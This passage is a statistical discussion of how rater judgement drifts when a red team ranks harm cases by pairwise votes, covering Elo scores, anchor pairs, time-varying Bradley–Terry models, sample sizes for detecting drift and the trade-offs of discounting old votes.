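When raters change how much weight they give to different harms, active ranking can leave cases in outdated tiers because it stops choosing a case once its tier seems clear. If it places a privacy case in a low tier in March, raters who care more about privacy in June won't see that case again. Their votes affect only the order of the remaining cases, which were selected using the March votes. Reserving some votes for random pairs can reveal this problem, as long as those pairs include cases that the algorithm has already placed.

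Elo scores are also difficult to interpret when raters' judgement drifts, because recent votes count for more. For a case with evenly matched opponents whose scores hold steady, the influence of a vote halves after about 30 more votes on that case if the step size K is 16, and after about 15 if K is 32. If raters change their priorities in June, the scores soon reflect only the new priorities, and a reader of the final list cannot tell that the order was different in March.

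An Elo score can also move when nobody's judgement has changed. In the same situation with K at 16, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 37 points, so a team that checks it in March and June could easily see a change of 50 points. It is better to keep the individual votes with their dates and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each period.

### Anchor pairs and other remedies

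An anchor pair is a fixed pair that the team shows raters at intervals to detect drift. Exam boards use a similar method. Baird and colleagues describe "seeded" answers that the chief examiner has already marked, which the software mixes in with the others so that markers don't recognise them. Donoghue and Sgammato, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe trend scoring, in which markers rescore answers from an earlier occasion.

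A red team needs two kinds of anchor pair. The first kind detects fatigue. Both of its cases should involve the same type of harm, and one should be clearly worse, winning perhaps 85% of votes. Close pairs are nearly useless for this because fatigue that lowers an 85% share of votes to 75% would lower a 55% share only to 53%, and detecting that change would take more than 11,000 votes per period.

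Anchor pairs meant to detect new weights should compare cases that involve different kinds of harm and split the votes almost evenly. If privacy cases gain half a unit, a privacy case that used to win 50% of votes against a case of another kind will win 62%. Fatigue hardly affects the votes on an even pair, and a new weight for a whole kind of harm hardly affects the votes on two cases of that kind, so the two sets of anchors help to distinguish fatigue from new weights.

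The full procedure has six steps:

1. **Choose the anchors** from a pilot, with several pairs of each type, so that one odd case can't cause a false alarm.
2. **Randomise the order.** Every period should include cases from the whole pool, and each rater should get them in a different random order. Drift then affects all cases about equally, instead of favouring those that happened to come late.
3. **Hide the anchors** among ordinary pairs in every period. New raters can't remember the pairs, but returning raters show whether individuals have changed, so it helps to have both.
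4. **Compare the results** with the first period, separately for the two types of anchor.
5. **Look for the cause.** If returning raters vote as before and newcomers don't, the pool has changed. If votes late in a session are closer to 50%, shorter sessions may solve the problem.
6. **Adjust the model or collect new votes.** Which is better depends on the size and cause of the change.

One adjustment is to let the scores vary with time, as Uto (2022) does for ratings in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*. The model gives each rater a separate strictness in each period and assumes that it is usually close to the previous period's value. It also estimates how far each rater's strictness tends to move between periods.

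For comparisons, strictness cancels, so the team should model the changes that remain. Let d be the shift for a kind of harm in period t, and let k(t) measure how sharply raters distinguish cases in that period. The log-odds that case i wins against case j are then

k(t) × [λi − λj + d(kind of i, t) − d(kind of j, t)]

In the first period, k is 1 and every d is 0. One kind of harm serves as the reference and has a d of 0 in every period. With 100 cases, five kinds of harm and four periods, this adds 15 unknowns to the model. Fitting a separate set of scores in each period would add 297. The smaller model can't detect a change that affects only one case, such as a joke that becomes offensive after a particular event.

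Another adjustment is to discount old votes, for example by halving each vote's weight every month. This is simple and doesn't require the team to know what changed, but it discards information when nothing has changed.

### The cost of detecting drift

Suppose the expected case wins 85% of the votes on the fatigue anchors in the first period, and the team wants to notice if this falls to 75%. The usual standards are a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of anchor votes needed in each period is approximately

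n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 250 votes, which would cost $90 at 36 cents a vote. As with other vote counts, the number rises steeply for smaller changes:

| Fall in agreement on the anchors | Anchor votes per period |
|---|---|
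| From 85% to 65% | 70 |
| From 85% to 75% | 250 |
| From 85% to 80% | 900 |

These figures assume independent votes, so the team would need more votes if they came from a small pool of raters. The team needs fewer votes if the same raters judge the same anchors both times. If 15% of answers switch away from the expected case and 5% switch towards it, about 155 repeated answers are enough to detect the ten-point fall.

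A team that checks every month also has to allow for false alarms. Twelve independent checks at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Reducing the level to 1% raises the number of votes required from 250 to about 370.

A fall from 85% to 75% is worth detecting because, if fatigue caused it, close pairs would need two to two and a half times as many votes. But a team with only 1,000 votes can hardly use 250 on fatigue anchors in each period, plus a similar number on the anchors for new weights. It would do better to collect all its votes within a few days, in short sessions, so that the raters' judgement has little time to change.

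### When old votes stop helping

Old votes can make an estimate worse while making it look more precise. Suppose the team has 400 votes from March comparing the walnut case with the home address case, and 100 from June. If the walnut case won 62% in March and 27% in June, the pooled share is 55%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. As an estimate for June, this is 28 points too high. The June votes alone have a larger standard error, about four points, but the March votes don't bias them.

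Adding old votes improves the estimate, on average, as long as the shift in judgement is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two periods' vote shares. On a fairly even pair, that limit is between five and six percentage points for 400 old votes and 100 new ones, and 22 points for ten old votes and ten new ones.

A team should therefore be reluctant to discard old votes on individual pairs, because chance usually distorts those results more than drift does. It should more readily replace old estimates of how raters weigh one kind of harm against another, since these combine hundreds of votes and even a modest drift can exceed their random error. The model with a shift for each kind of harm keeps the old votes but re-estimates the shifts from new ones.

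Discounting also limits how much evidence a team can accumulate. If it collects 1,000 votes a month and halves their weight every month, the 4,000 votes collected over four months are worth about 2,650 equally weighted votes. This equivalent number never exceeds 3,000, however long the team continues. If it stops collecting, the relative weights stay the same and the calculated error doesn't grow, but the votes become a less reliable guide to what raters think now. The team therefore has to keep collecting votes for as long as it uses the ranking, even on cases that seemed settled.
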